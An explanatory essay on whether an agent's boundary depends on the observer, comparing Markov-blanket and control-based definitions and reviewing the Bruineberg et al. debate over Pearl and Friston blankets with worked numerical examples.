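# Does an agent's boundary depend on the observer? Markov blankets and control-defined selves

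## What does it mean to say that an agent's boundary depends on who draws it?

An agent is a system that can steer outcomes toward a goal. Animals and robots are the usual examples, and some writers would add thermostats. Anyone studying an agent has to know where it stops before they can distinguish acting from being pushed. The agent's boundary divides a larger system's variables into those that belong to the agent and those that do not. The natural place to draw it seems to be the skin for an animal and the casing for a robot.

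The standard case against that answer is a blind man walking with a stick. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), a paper on language learning in machines, cites versions of it from the philosophers Hermann Lotze, in 1888, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. When the stick hits a kerb, the man notices the kerb at the tip more than any change of pressure in his palm, and some philosophers hold that he feels the resistance of the ground directly. That is a reason to count the stick as part of him. Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body* describes a similar experience that the neuroscientist Luke Miller had with a curtain rod in his apartment. He could tell without looking where along the rod it had struck something, and he went on to study this in his laboratory.

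There are equally plain reasons to count the stick out. It has no nerves, and the man is still the same man after he puts it down. Critics of the view that minds extend into tools also say it commits a logical error, the coupling/constitution fallacy. Two things can depend closely on each other without one being part of the other, just as a sailor's every move depends on the wind although the wind is not part of the sailor.

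In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) imagined being a blind man with a stick and asked whether his mental system would begin at the handle, at his skin or halfway up the stick. He called these "nonsense questions". The stick is a pathway along which differences travel, and he advised drawing the boundary so that it cuts no pathway the explanation needs. An explanation of how the man walks needs the whole loop of street, stick and man, but the stick is irrelevant to how he eats when he sits down to lunch. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the physicist Niels Bohr also used a person with a stick to make much the same point. Depending on the activity, the stick may or may not belong to the person who acts and observes.

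So the same man, holding the same stick, has two different boundaries. This could be a harmless fact about descriptions or a serious problem for the idea of an agent, depending on what exactly varies. Identifying what varies requires a few definitions.

### Variables, grain and screening

Any description of the man starts from a list of quantities, called the variable set, such as the angle of his wrist, the pressure on his palm, the position of the tip and the height of the kerb. The description ignores or averages over anything not on the list. Its grain is how finely it resolves these quantities in space, time and value. For example, it might record the pressure on his palm as one number per second, or as a thousand numbers per second for each square centimetre of skin.

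Two variables are dependent when knowing one helps to predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them no longer helps to predict the other. Suppose the man's only clue to the firmness of the ground is the pressure on his palm. Then someone who knows the full history of that pressure learns nothing more about what he believes by testing the ground. If he also hears the tap of the tip, the pressure history is no longer enough, and one must also know what reaches his ear.

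A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does this job for a whole inside and a whole outside: given the blanket, the two are conditionally independent. The blanket screens one from the other. In symbols, with i for the inside, e for the outside and b for the blanket,

P(i, e | b) = P(i | b) × P(e | b).

The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's 1988 work on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* how to find a blanket in such a diagram. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its own arrows reach) and the other parents of those children. In their example network of twenty variables, one variable's blanket has six members, two of each kind.

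The blanket includes co-parents because two unrelated causes become dependent for anyone who knows their common effect. A jolt at the handle can come from a stone or from an unrelated slip of the grip. A man who has felt the jolt and knows that his grip held can infer the stone.

A Markov blanket need not be minimal. The set of all the other variables in a model is trivially a blanket for any one of them. The smallest set that still screens the variable off from the rest is called its Markov boundary, though Bruineberg and colleagues, like many writers, use "Markov blanket" for this smallest set. Despite its name, a Markov boundary is a set of variables in a probability model, and it takes a further step to claim that it is the edge of an agent. Whether that step is legitimate is disputed, and *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) describes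 the competing views as instrumental and ontological readings of blankets.

An example with invented numbers illustrates screening. Let i be the man's estimate of how firm the ground is, b the pressure on his palm, and e the actual firmness under the tip. Let the three be jointly Gaussian (the bell curve extended to three variables), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.8 between i and b, 0.8 between b and e, and 0.64 between i and e.

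For someone who does not know b, the ground is informative about the estimate. If e is 1, the best guess for i is 0.64, and i varies around that guess with variance 1 − 0.64², or about 0.59. For someone who does know b, the covariance left over between i and e is

cov(i, e | b) = 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0,

and the variance left over in each of them is

var(i | b) = var(e | b) = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means full independence, so b screens i from e completely. An observer who reads b = 1 should guess i = 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and should keep that guess whatever he then learns about the ground. These numbers come from setting i to 0.8 times b plus 0.6 times some noise, and e to 0.8 times b plus 0.6 times independent noise, so that i and e have only b in common. The 0.36 is the square of 0.6.

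### Acting on a variable

Everything so far concerns prediction. In an intervention, someone sets a variable to a value, overriding whatever normally produces it, and then looks at what else changes. Correlations alone do not determine what will change, because three different causal arrangements produce exactly the correlations above but respond differently when someone sets b to 1.

| Causal arrangement | Average of i after setting b to 1 | Average of e after setting b to 1 |
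|---|---|---|
| b drives both i and e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| e drives b, and b drives i | 0.8 | 0 |
| i drives b, and b drives e | 0 | 0.8 |

The middle row shows the man feeling the ground. If an experimenter squeezes his palm, the man's estimate changes but the ground does not. In the bottom row, influence runs outward, as when he pushes the stick against something loose. The blanket is b in all three rows.

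A system controls a variable when it can intervene, through its choice of actions, to bring that variable reliably to one value or another. An agent that can set b has no control over e in the middle row of the table and some control in the top and bottom rows. That control is loose because e still varies around its new average with a standard deviation of 0.6.

### Two definitions of the edge

On the blanket definition, an agent is a set of inside variables together with the Markov blanket that screens them from everything else. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) states a strong form of this definition, in which any object that an observer can tell apart from the rest of a system while observing it must have a boundary, and that boundary must be a Markov blanket between the paths of the inside variables and those of the outside variables. The paper then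 uses "boundary" and "blanket" interchangeably and calls the inside plus the blanket a "particle", which can be anything from a speck to a planet, including a person. The definition belongs to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that systems which keep a boundary can be described as inferring the causes of what reaches it. Active inference, the principle's accompanying theory of behaviour, divides the blanket into variables that sense the environment and variables that act on it.

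For the man with the stick, the blanket can be the pressure on his palm, with the stick outside. It can also be the force at the tip, with the stick inside, provided that the ground affects the stick and the man only through that force. In a chain of influences, more than one link can screen off what lies on one side from what lies on the other.

On the control definition, the agent ends where its control ends. The best-known statement of this is in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it, so the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may understand its environment perfectly, as a person may understand a Rubik's cube, and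 still have to work to change it.

Taken strictly, the rule leaves very little inside the agent. Sutton and Barto put a robot's motors and sensors in the environment, along with a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also put rewards outside, even though a body presumably computes them internally, because rewards define the task and the agent must not be able to alter them at will. A looser version counts whatever the agent can reliably set by its own actions as part of the agent. On that version the man's arm is part of him, and so is the stick while he grips it firmly. Formal accounts of control differ over how reliable the control has to be and how to measure that reliability.

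### What the edge can depend on

Either definition can be applied only after someone has chosen a set of variables. If that set includes only nerve signals and pressures on the skin, the stick is neither inside nor outside the boundary. If someone removes b from the Gaussian example, i and e still have a correlation of 0.64, and no remaining variable screens them off from each other.

Two people who agree on what to list may still draw an agent's boundary differently if they describe it at different levels of detail. Measured to the nearest centimetre, the man's stick is rigid, so anyone who knows how he holds it knows where the tip is. Measured to a tenth of a millimetre, it bends and vibrates, and the tip moves in ways that the hand does not determine. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024), a paper on robot control, describes the living body as a hierarchy of Markov blankets, one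 around each cell, one around each organ and one around the whole. Descriptions can also differ in timescale. In Sutton and Barto's framework, an action can be a voltage that a robot sends to a motor or a person's decision to go to graduate school.

Observers need thresholds and horizons because real systems rarely give exact zeros. Suppose the correlation between i and e in the example were 0.66 instead of 0.64. The covariance left given b would be 0.02, which makes the partial correlation (the correlation that remains once b is accounted for) about 0.06. Someone who ignores any dependence below 0.1 will still count b as a blanket, while someone who insists on exact independence will not, although he would need more than a thousand observations before a standard test could distinguish so small a value from zero. For control, the matching choice is the horizon, the length of time or number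 of actions over which the agent may try. Within a second the man can place the tip of his stick but cannot clear the pavement of stones, whereas within an hour he can do both.

The describer's purpose usually affects the boundary through the choices already named. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) use the example of a person at a computer to show how much purpose can change the boundary while the physical set-up stays the same. A designer who wants to simulate users can treat the person as the agent and the computer as part of the environment. A researcher who wants to study the whole loop can treat both as agents, each being the other's environment. An engineer who wants to build a mediator between the two can treat the interface as the agent, with the person and the computer together as its environment.

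A describer chooses variables, a grain, thresholds and a horizon before any boundary can appear, and these choices make up a frame. Abel and colleagues, who coin "agent reference frame" for reinforcement learning, use the word more broadly. Their frame includes the boundary itself, a reference (such as a set of causal variables) for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

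### Relative and arbitrary

A boundary is observer-relative if it depends on a choice made by whoever describes the system. Calling it arbitrary is a stronger claim, that nothing favours one choice over another. For example, a passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. The speaker chooses which speed to report, but once they have chosen, its value is a matter of fact.

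Similarly, in the Gaussian example, an observer can leave b off his list, but if he keeps all three variables, he cannot make e the blanket between i and b. Given e, the covariance between i and b is 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.288. This corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.62, which is too large for any reasonable threshold to treat as zero. Facts can also constrain the choice of frame. Bateson let the boundary depend on the question, but he ruled out some boundaries for a given question. For example, an explanation of the man's walk that draws the boundary at the handle of his stick leaves out the reason he stepped up at the kerb.

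It is less clear how much choice such constraints leave. Sutton and Barto raise this question in an exercise about driving a car. One can define the driver's actions at the pedals and steering wheel, where the tyres meet the road, at the muscles, or at the level of deciding where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is "a free choice". They come close to an answer when they say that the boundary follows from the states, actions and rewards that someone has selected, though they concede that selecting states and actions well is still more art than science.

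Abel and colleagues write that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments", but their examples show only that it is relative, in the sense that different commitments give different verdicts. Arbitrariness would also require that no principle can rank the commitments. They are more cautious about this than their wording suggests. They call it unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and they name one candidate, the frame's predictive or explanatory power.

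## Are Markov blankets tools of inference or boundaries in the world?

Pearl used Markov blankets to help computers reason under uncertainty. Since 2012, Friston and others have used the term for the boundary of a living thing. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the second use does not follow from the first, and that the success of Markov blankets in statistics does not support treating them as boundaries of living things. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2022 with 35 commentaries, some by people whose work it criticises.

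### How a blanket shortens a calculation

Bruineberg and colleagues explain the original use with a version of Pearl's own example, a burglar alarm. The alarm reacts to movement, which a burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause, and a power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. That makes eight yes-or-no variables, and a full table of their joint probabilities would need 2⁸ − 1 = 255 numbers. The network needs only 18, because no variable depends directly on more than two others:

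P(all eight) = P(burglar) × P(cat) × P(surge) × P(tinnitus) × P(movement | burglar, cat) × P(alarm | movement, surge) × P(Gloria calls | alarm) × P(John calls | alarm, tinnitus).

The blanket of "movement" consists of its parents (burglar and cat), its child (alarm) and its co-parent (surge). The blanket of "John calls" consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Anyone who knows the state of both can work out how likely John is to call, and learning about the cat would not change the answer.

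Blankets are most useful when many variables are hidden. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the hidden variables x given the observations y, but computing it exactly can mean summing over every combination of hidden values. Variational inference avoids this by choosing a simpler distribution q(x) and adjusting it until it is as close as possible to the right answer, p(x | y). The quantity to minimise is the variational free energy,

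F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, y)],

where E_q is an average taken under q. F equals the divergence between q(x) and p(x | y), minus ln p(y). Since ln p(y) does not depend on q, lowering F brings q closer to the right answer. In a common simplification, the mean-field approximation, q is a product of separate factors, one for each hidden variable, and the computer improves them one at a time. With the others held fixed, the best factor for a variable x_i satisfies

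ln q(x_i) = E_others[ln p(x, y)] + constant.

The logarithm turns the product for the alarm network into a sum of eight terms, and only the terms that contain x_i can affect its factor. For "movement" these are ln P(movement | burglar, cat) and ln P(alarm | movement, surge). The other four variables in these terms make up the blanket, so the blanket is the list of what the computer has to look up to update one variable.

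In this use, a blanket belongs to a model. If someone adds a variable for the battery of John's phone, the blanket of "John calls" grows from two members to three, although nothing about John has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues note that a sensible modeller leaves phone batteries out, because they complicate the network without making it more useful for its purpose.

### From the scientist's model to the organism's edge

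Active inference at first used blankets in much the same way. The theory treats an organism as a statistician that must estimate the causes of its sensory data from those data alone, though it can also act to change them. A neuroscientist who studies the organism is therefore building a model of the organism's own model. In a 2019 study that Bruineberg and colleagues describe, Thomas Parr and co-workers compared several models that a brain might use to direct its gaze. They scored each model by how well it predicted eye movements and magnetic recordings of brain activity, with a penalty for complexity.

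In such work a blanket can be part of the scientist's model or part of the model that the scientist attributes to the brain, but either way it is not the brain's boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues consider this use uncontroversial, and they find it almost redundant in some of Friston's early papers. In several papers from 2007 and 2008, the variables fall into only three groups, so the blanket of each group is the other two.

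The change came in a 2012 paper by Friston and Ao and in Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013). In both papers, a blanket describes a relation within a physical system that changes over time, and it serves as the boundary between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to confusing two kinds of marks on a map: those that represent real things, such as rivers, and those that only help the reader, such as contour lines. They argue that blankets began as aids, like contour lines, and that people came to treat them as real things, like rivers.

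### The primordial soup

*Life as we know it* supports the new use with a simulation of a "primordial soup", which Friston offered as a proof of principle for how living things might acquire a boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues, who had the simulation's code, reconstruct the procedure as follows.

1. Friston let particles move through a simulated viscous fluid. Each particle has a position and three numbers that describe its electrochemical state. The particles act on each other through Newtonian forces and electrochemical ones, both over short distances only.
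2. He prevented a third of the particles from exerting any electrochemical influence on the others.
3. He ran the simulation until the particles had formed something like a blob, stopped it, and treated the system as having reached a steady state.
4. He drew up a coupling matrix (an adjacency matrix) with a row and a column for each particle. An entry is 1 if the row's particle electrochemically affects the column's particle, and 0 otherwise. He then read the matrix as a network, with an arrow for each 1.
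5. Using spectral graph theory, which finds clusters in a network from the eigenvectors of its matrix, he picked out the eight most densely coupled nodes and stipulated that these were the internal states.
6. He collected the parents, children and co-parents of those eight as their blanket and counted everything else as external.
7. He divided the blanket in two. Members with external parents became sensory states, and the rest became active states.

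When Friston coloured the particles by group, the sensory and active ones formed a layer around the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues describe Friston's paper as a milestone that later writers often cite as proof that Markov blankets are more than a statistical tool.

They do not find the layer surprising, since the particles are densely packed and only near neighbours interact. For example, if seven particles sit in a row, each affects only its immediate neighbours, and the fourth is the inside, then its parents and children are the third and the fifth. Its co-parents are the second and the sixth, because they also affect the third and the fifth. The procedure returns a shell two particles thick on each side, and only the first and the seventh are external.

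The same procedure finds a blanket around any other starting point. If the fourth and fifth particles are the inside, the blanket is the second, third, sixth and seventh. If the second is the inside, the blanket is the first, third and fourth. Every particle in this row has a blanket, so having one cannot distinguish an organism from the rest of the soup. In his simulation, Friston made that distinction at step 5, when he chose the eight nodes.

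Bruineberg and colleagues object to the choice of eight because a different cutoff on the measure of coupling would have given a larger or smaller number. As far as they can tell, the choice was mostly pragmatic, and the reasons for it are unclear. They also see no reason to count only electrochemical influence as a connection when the particles exert Newtonian forces as well. This matters because a third of the particles have no electrochemical influence by design, yet they can still push their neighbours. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would also produce a very different matrix. Finally, Friston's paper does not make clear whether the system had reached a steady state when he stopped it.

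Reading the matrix as one of Pearl's networks is also difficult because those networks contain no loops, whereas particles in a fluid affect each other in both directions. Bruineberg and colleagues report that Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted in 2021 that a coupling matrix has no direct relation to Pearl's blankets and listed extra conditions under which the two agree. Mathematicians have since tested how often physical systems meet such conditions.

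Someone who accepts all seven steps still has only a labelled matrix. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the real soup in which life began, the simulation that idealises it, and the matrix abstracted from the simulation. The labels "internal" and "sensory" come from the matrix. Friston applied them to the simulated particles, and then wrote of systems that "possess" a blanket. The simulation does not independently support that last claim, because it includes no test that could have shown the blanket to be in the wrong place.

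### Two blankets and two projects

Bruineberg and colleagues propose separate names for the two uses. A Pearl blanket, or inferential blanket, is a property of a statistical model that someone uses to simplify inference. A Friston blanket, or ontological blanket, is a real boundary between a system and its environment. They credit the term "Friston blanket" to Martin Biehl.

Writers easily slide from treating a Markov blanket as a tool of inference to treating it as a boundary in the world. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston first wrote that the boundary of an organism "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which commits them to little. A page later they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The philosopher Jakob Hohwy wrote in 2017 that if the blanket breaks down, the agent disappears. Maxwell Ramstead, Paul Badcock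 and Friston gave as examples of blankets the surface of a cell, the sensory surfaces of the body and well-chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province. The philosopher Andy Clark was more careful, taking the discovery of a blanket to indicate that a system has some kind of boundary and adding that there can be several such boundaries and that they can change.

The two kinds of blanket belong to two research projects. In "inference with a model", an organism or a scientist uses a model to work out what is going on, and blankets are a technical convenience inside the model. In "inference within a model", the scientist treats the organism and its environment as one network and looks for the organism's boundary in it. The free energy principle makes the two projects easy to confuse, because its proponents often hold that an organism is a model of its environment rather than having one.

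Allen himself sided with the critics. In *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism* (2022), he complained that researchers borrow computational terms without engaging with the mathematics, and present a ready-made model with new parameters as a new theory of emotion or the sense of the body. One of his examples was a paper he had written with Friston and others.

Andrews (2022), in *Making reification concrete*, thought the charge of confusion went too far. Andrews defines reification as mapping a formal structure onto the world in a way that misleads people about the world's causes. On this definition, talking as if an organism were a network is not enough to count as reification. It is a modelling gambit, like children pretending that sand is lava, and is harmless as long as everyone remembers the pretence. This is a fair defence of much loose phrasing, but some authors meant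 their claims literally. Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors wrote in 2019 that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological", and that they were letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries".

### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to test whether a blanket could be the edge of an agent. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a motor command from the brain, and a third person could move the leg by kicking it. In the network, the doctor's intention leads to the hammer strike and the patient's intention leads to the motor command. The strike and the command both lead to the spinal neurons, and the spinal neurons and the third person's kick both lead to the movement.

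If the motor command is the internal state, its blanket consists of its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the firing of the spinal neurons) and its co-parent (the doctor's hammer). By the rule from the soup, the hammer is a sensory state, since its own parent, the doctor's intention, is external. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket still includes something outside the patient's body, because their child is the movement, and the movement's other parent is the third person's kick.

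The hammer can't be left out of the blanket by stipulation, because the blanket would then no longer screen off the motor command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hammer strike and a motor command each occur in a tenth of all moments, independently, and that the spinal neurons fire whenever at least one of them occurs. The neurons then fire in 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 of all moments. Leaving the patient's intention aside, the probability of a command given only that the neurons fired is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that the hammer struck lowers it to 0.1, and learning that it did not raises it to 1. The hammer is therefore informative about the command even when we know the neurons fired.

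Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a defender of Friston blankets must either keep the co-parents and so include parts of the environment in the agent's boundary, or drop them and give up the idea that conditional independence marks the boundary.

Some replies address the knee-jerk example itself. In *Nothing but a useful tool? (F)utility and the free-energy principle*, Matteo Colombo (2022) points out that a boundary can be surprising and still be real. A realist can say that if the model is accurate, the hammer is part of the patient's boundary and we should revise our intuition. In *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, Casper Hesp (2022) argues that the problem disappears in systems whose parts interact only locally and settle at different speeds, because every co-parent of a state is then also one of its parents. The knee-jerk network doesn't meet this condition, since the hammer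 affects the spinal neurons without affecting the motor command. Hesp's answer would work for systems that do meet it, but someone would have to show that a given organism is one of them.

A third reply is that the network is too crude. The hammer strikes a tendon, the tendon stretches a muscle, and a nerve carries a signal from the muscle to the spinal cord. If the modeller adds that signal as a variable, it replaces the hammer as the co-parent of the motor command, and the blanket is back inside the body. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and use it against the ontological reading. If the hammer's place in the blanket depends on whether the modeller includes a nerve signal, then the modeller partly determines where the blanket lies. There is also no obvious place to stop refining the network. They cite the philosopher Michael Anderson, who observed that there is always a cause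 closer to the brain than the world at the fingertip, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The argument needs only that blankets move when a modeller changes the variables or the grain, though how far they move can be calculated.

I think this second argument is stronger, because the hammer example shows only that a blanket need not coincide with the skin, which defenders can accept.

Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) add, in *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing*, that the strike is an intervention for the doctor but an event in the world for the patient. Agents need this distinction to learn from what they do, and they note that even rats distinguish a light that signals food from a light they have switched on by pressing a button. They infer that the blankets that matter for cognition are part of an agent's own model of itself and the world. On their view, the choice of what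 falls inside a system depends on the modeller's goal and cannot settle where the system's physical boundary lies.

### One construct or two?

In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) asks whether Pearl's blankets and his own are different things, and answers "yes and no". He describes Pearl's as minimal blankets in static networks without loops, and his own as the same thing in networks that unfold over time. The dynamic case needs more care because conditional independence is defined only relative to a probability density, and a changing system has both a density over states, into which it settles, and a density over the whole paths it can take. Friston suspects that this complication, rather than any change of concept, has puzzled philosophers.

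Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, rejects the distinction outright and says that both kinds "*just are*" Markov blankets in different mathematical contexts. He compares them to the sequence produced by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. No natural number lies between consecutive members of this sequence, but infinitely many real numbers do. He argues that the number 1 is the same object in both settings, although its properties differ.

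Friston and Ramstead are right that the definition is the same in both settings, and Bruineberg and colleagues themselves note that Friston blankets apply it to processes in time. But Ramstead's analogy also supports his opponents. A proof that no number lies between 1 and 2 holds for the integers but not for the reals. Similarly, a variable's parents, children and co-parents are guaranteed to screen it off from the rest of a network without loops, but *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) points out that they generally do not in a system with feedback. So even if the two kinds of blanket are one construct, Bruineberg and colleagues' warning still holds that the credibility of Pearl blankets does not automatically extend to Friston blankets.

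In *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories* (2022), the neuroscientist Jeff Beck distinguishes the traditional use of blankets, which applies them to the hidden variables of a model, from that of Friston's followers, who apply them to observations. A blanket over observations picks out an object in the data, and someone who keeps track of the object's surface can ignore its inside when predicting what happens outside it. Beck thinks that everyone, including scientists and philosophers, has only models, and that any special standing Friston blankets might have comes from the observations. This gives the view that blankets are boundaries in the world a more modest basis, but the observer still has to choose what to record. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of brain scans that measure activity in small blocks of tissue. Nobody can recover the firing of individual neurons from these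 scans, let alone a blanket around one.

### The premises that mathematics does not supply

Bruineberg and colleagues sum up their case as a dilemma. People can use blankets as Pearl did, which is philosophically innocent but doesn't establish where a mind or an organism ends. Or they can claim that blankets are real boundaries, a more exciting thesis that needs further premises about how the mathematics relates to the world. In an earlier version of the article, they said bluntly that these premises, rather than the mathematics, would then provide most of the support for the thesis.

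Bruineberg and colleagues consider three forms that the added premise could take. A literalist holds that the world simply is a network of nested networks, a substantial metaphysical thesis that does not follow from the equations. A realist holds that blankets in a good model represent real boundaries, and so needs a reason to prefer one model over the others. The usual method, Bayesian model selection, favours the model that explains a given set of data most economically, so the result depends on the data and on which models are compared. An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world this way. Bruineberg and colleagues call this position less problematic but also less interesting.

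Some realists narrow the claim and count a blanket as a boundary only if the system inside it minimises free energy. But too many systems meet this condition. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that the description fits the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Other researchers have applied blankets to the Earth's climate and to chemical reactions controlled by enzymes. A realist could accept that a governor is an agent, though Bruineberg and colleagues expect few to do so.

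*Return of the math*, by the psychologist Lincoln Colling (2022), uses an older case to show what the missing premise might look like. When two people sit side by side and swing their legs, the same equations describe their coordination and that of one person's two wrists. Because the equations cannot be split into one part per person, some theorists concluded that the two people form a single system. But pendulum clocks also synchronize when they hang on the same wall, and not when they hang on opposite walls. The equations do not predict which clocks will synchronize. For that, one has to know that vibrations travel through the wall. Colling argues that such facts about the mechanism justify both the model and the boundary, and that anyone who draws boundaries with Markov blankets needs to give a similar account. This seems to me the most constructive suggestion in the exchange, because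 it shows defenders what kind of evidence would help them.

Marco Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, thinks that Bruineberg and colleagues were too generous even to the instrumentalist. A blanket is always the blanket of some target variable, so using it to find out what the target system is would be circular. In the soup, for example, Friston needed his eight internal nodes before he could draw a blanket around them. The objection is sound against anyone who expects to discover agents using blankets alone, but it is weaker against someone who already knows roughly where the organism is, say from having a cell under a microscope, and wants to know which of its variables form the interface.

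Ramstead accepts the instrumentalist option and denies that it is dull. He regards the free energy principle as part of physics, not metaphysics, and favours the view that all models are literally false but serve as useful fictions. On this view, inference with a model and inference within one are not deeply different, because in both cases a scientist uses blankets to build a model of something. He says his "formal ontology" was always an attempt to build testable models of boundaries, which scientists can compare and improve with the same Bayesian methods they use elsewhere. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that the mathematics determines where minds and organisms end. It also requires the models to be useful, and Colombo doubts that anyone has shown this. He finds it unclear that active inference models fit the data, make new predictions or guide interventions.

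*The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) replies to the commentaries by asking whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits us to about reality, and what they can explain. It ends by criticizing the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle, so the debate did not resolve the disagreement between the two camps.

Still, Friston had conceded that the principle privileges no particular blanket, citing the knee-jerk example to illustrate the many ways to carve up a system. In a 2021 paper on the brain, he and his co-authors had already disclaimed any "pretense that there is any unique particular partition". But he says that he uses blankets to model the actual boundaries of living systems, whether or not one is a realist about the models, and he did not concede that blankets are mere tools.

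Friston also denies that blankets are arbitrary just because they aren't unique, and the knee-jerk network supports him. An observer may start from the motor command or from the spinal neurons, but one who starts from the command cannot leave the hammer out of the blanket and keep the screening, because the probabilities of 0.53 and 0.1 do not depend on the observer's preferences. But Friston's answer applies to "a set of states at a particular scale" that someone has already supplied. The disputed choices in the soup, such as which forces count and how strong a link must be, are choices about how to supply that set.

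## How does a blanket move when the variables or the grain change?

In replying to the charge of arbitrariness, Friston takes a set of states at some scale as given. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle does not specify any particular variables, large-scale or small-scale, although understanding the brain requires some. The Gaussian example of the man and his stick is small enough to show what happens when the observer chooses a different set of variables.

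Recall that i (the man's estimate of how firm the ground is) and e (the actual firmness) each equal 0.8 times b (the pressure on his palm) plus independent noise of variance 0.36. Suppose that the observer knows something less than b, which leaves b with a variance of v. Then

cov(i, e) = 0.64v and var(i) = var(e) = 0.64v + 0.36,

so the correlation that remains is 0.64v / (0.64v + 0.36). It is 0 when v is 0 (the observer knows b) and 0.64 when v is 1 (he knows nothing about it).

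### Recording the blanket less finely

Suppose the observer records only whether the pressure b is above or below average. When it is above average, b follows half of a bell curve, with mean √(2/π), about 0.80, and variance 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. The ground's firmness and the estimate then have a covariance of 0.64 × 0.363 = 0.233 and a variance of 0.593 each, so their correlation is about 0.39. Among the moments when the palm feels above-average pressure, firmer ground still goes with a higher estimate, because both tend to rise with the pressure.

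Dividing the pressure into four equally likely ranges works better. The leftover correlation is about 0.06 in the two middle ranges and about 0.30 in the two outer ones. An observer who ignores correlations below 0.1 would find a blanket at moderate pressures but none when the man presses very hard or very lightly.

Measurement noise has a similar effect. If a sensor reports b plus an error of variance 1, b still has a variance of 0.5 given the reading. The leftover correlation is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47, although nothing in the man or the ground has changed. The observer can bring the correlation down to 0.1 by averaging fifteen independent readings. Recording "above average" fifteen times would not reduce it, because the repeats add no information.

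A coarse spatial grain can produce this noise. Suppose the sensor pad covers two patches of skin and outputs their average, and only one patch is related to the stick. If the pressure on the other patch is independent and has variance 1, it acts as the error, and the correlation is again 0.47.

Only coarsening b can destroy the blanket. Since i and e are independent given b, any summary of i is also independent of any summary of e given b. The observer can therefore record the man's estimate as "firm" or "soft" and the ground as "pavement" or "grass" without losing the blanket. Leaving out part of the inside can also make a blanket appear. Suppose the man's ears register the tap of the stick but he ignores the sound when he judges the ground. The pressure screens off his estimate from the ground but not his ears, so an observer who includes the ears finds no blanket at the palm, while one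 who omits them does.

How coarse the record of b can be depends on the man as well as the observer. In the example, each value of b predicts a different estimate, so no coarser record screens completely. If the man responded only to whether the pressure was above average, it would be enough to record just that.

### Mixing the variables

An observer may also keep all the information and describe it with different quantities. Let s = (i + e)/√2 and d = (i − e)/√2. Apart from the scaling, d is the error in the man's estimate, which a psychologist might well want to study. Given b,

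cov(s, d | b) = ½ [var(i | b) − var(e | b)] = ½ (0.36 − 0.36) = 0.

So b screens s from d just as it screens i from e. With the same data and the same blanket, one observer can take the man's estimate as the inside and the ground as the outside, while another can take the man's error as the inside and a blend of his estimate and the ground as the outside. The two insides are incompatible, since knowing i does not reveal d, and neither is part of the other.

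Because d happens to be independent of b, s and d would be independent even without a blanket. Some other mixtures of i and e are independent only when b is known. For example, u = 0.8i + 0.6e and w = 0.8e − 0.6i have a correlation of about 0.23 when the observer ignores b and exactly 0 when he knows it. There are infinitely many such pairs, because any rotation of i and e preserves their independence given b.

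This freedom has limits, which appear when the ground is less closely tied to the pressure. Set the correlation between e and b to 0.6, and that between i and e to 0.48, so that b still screens them. The variance left in e is now 0.64, while the variance left in i is still 0.36. For the sum and difference,

cov(s, d | b) = ½ (0.36 − 0.64) = −0.14.

The sum and the difference each have a remaining variance of 0.5, so their correlation given b is −0.28. The pressure is a blanket between the estimate and the ground, but not between their sum and difference. An observer can recover the second description by dividing i by 0.6 and e by 0.8, which equalises the remaining variances, and then taking the sum and difference.

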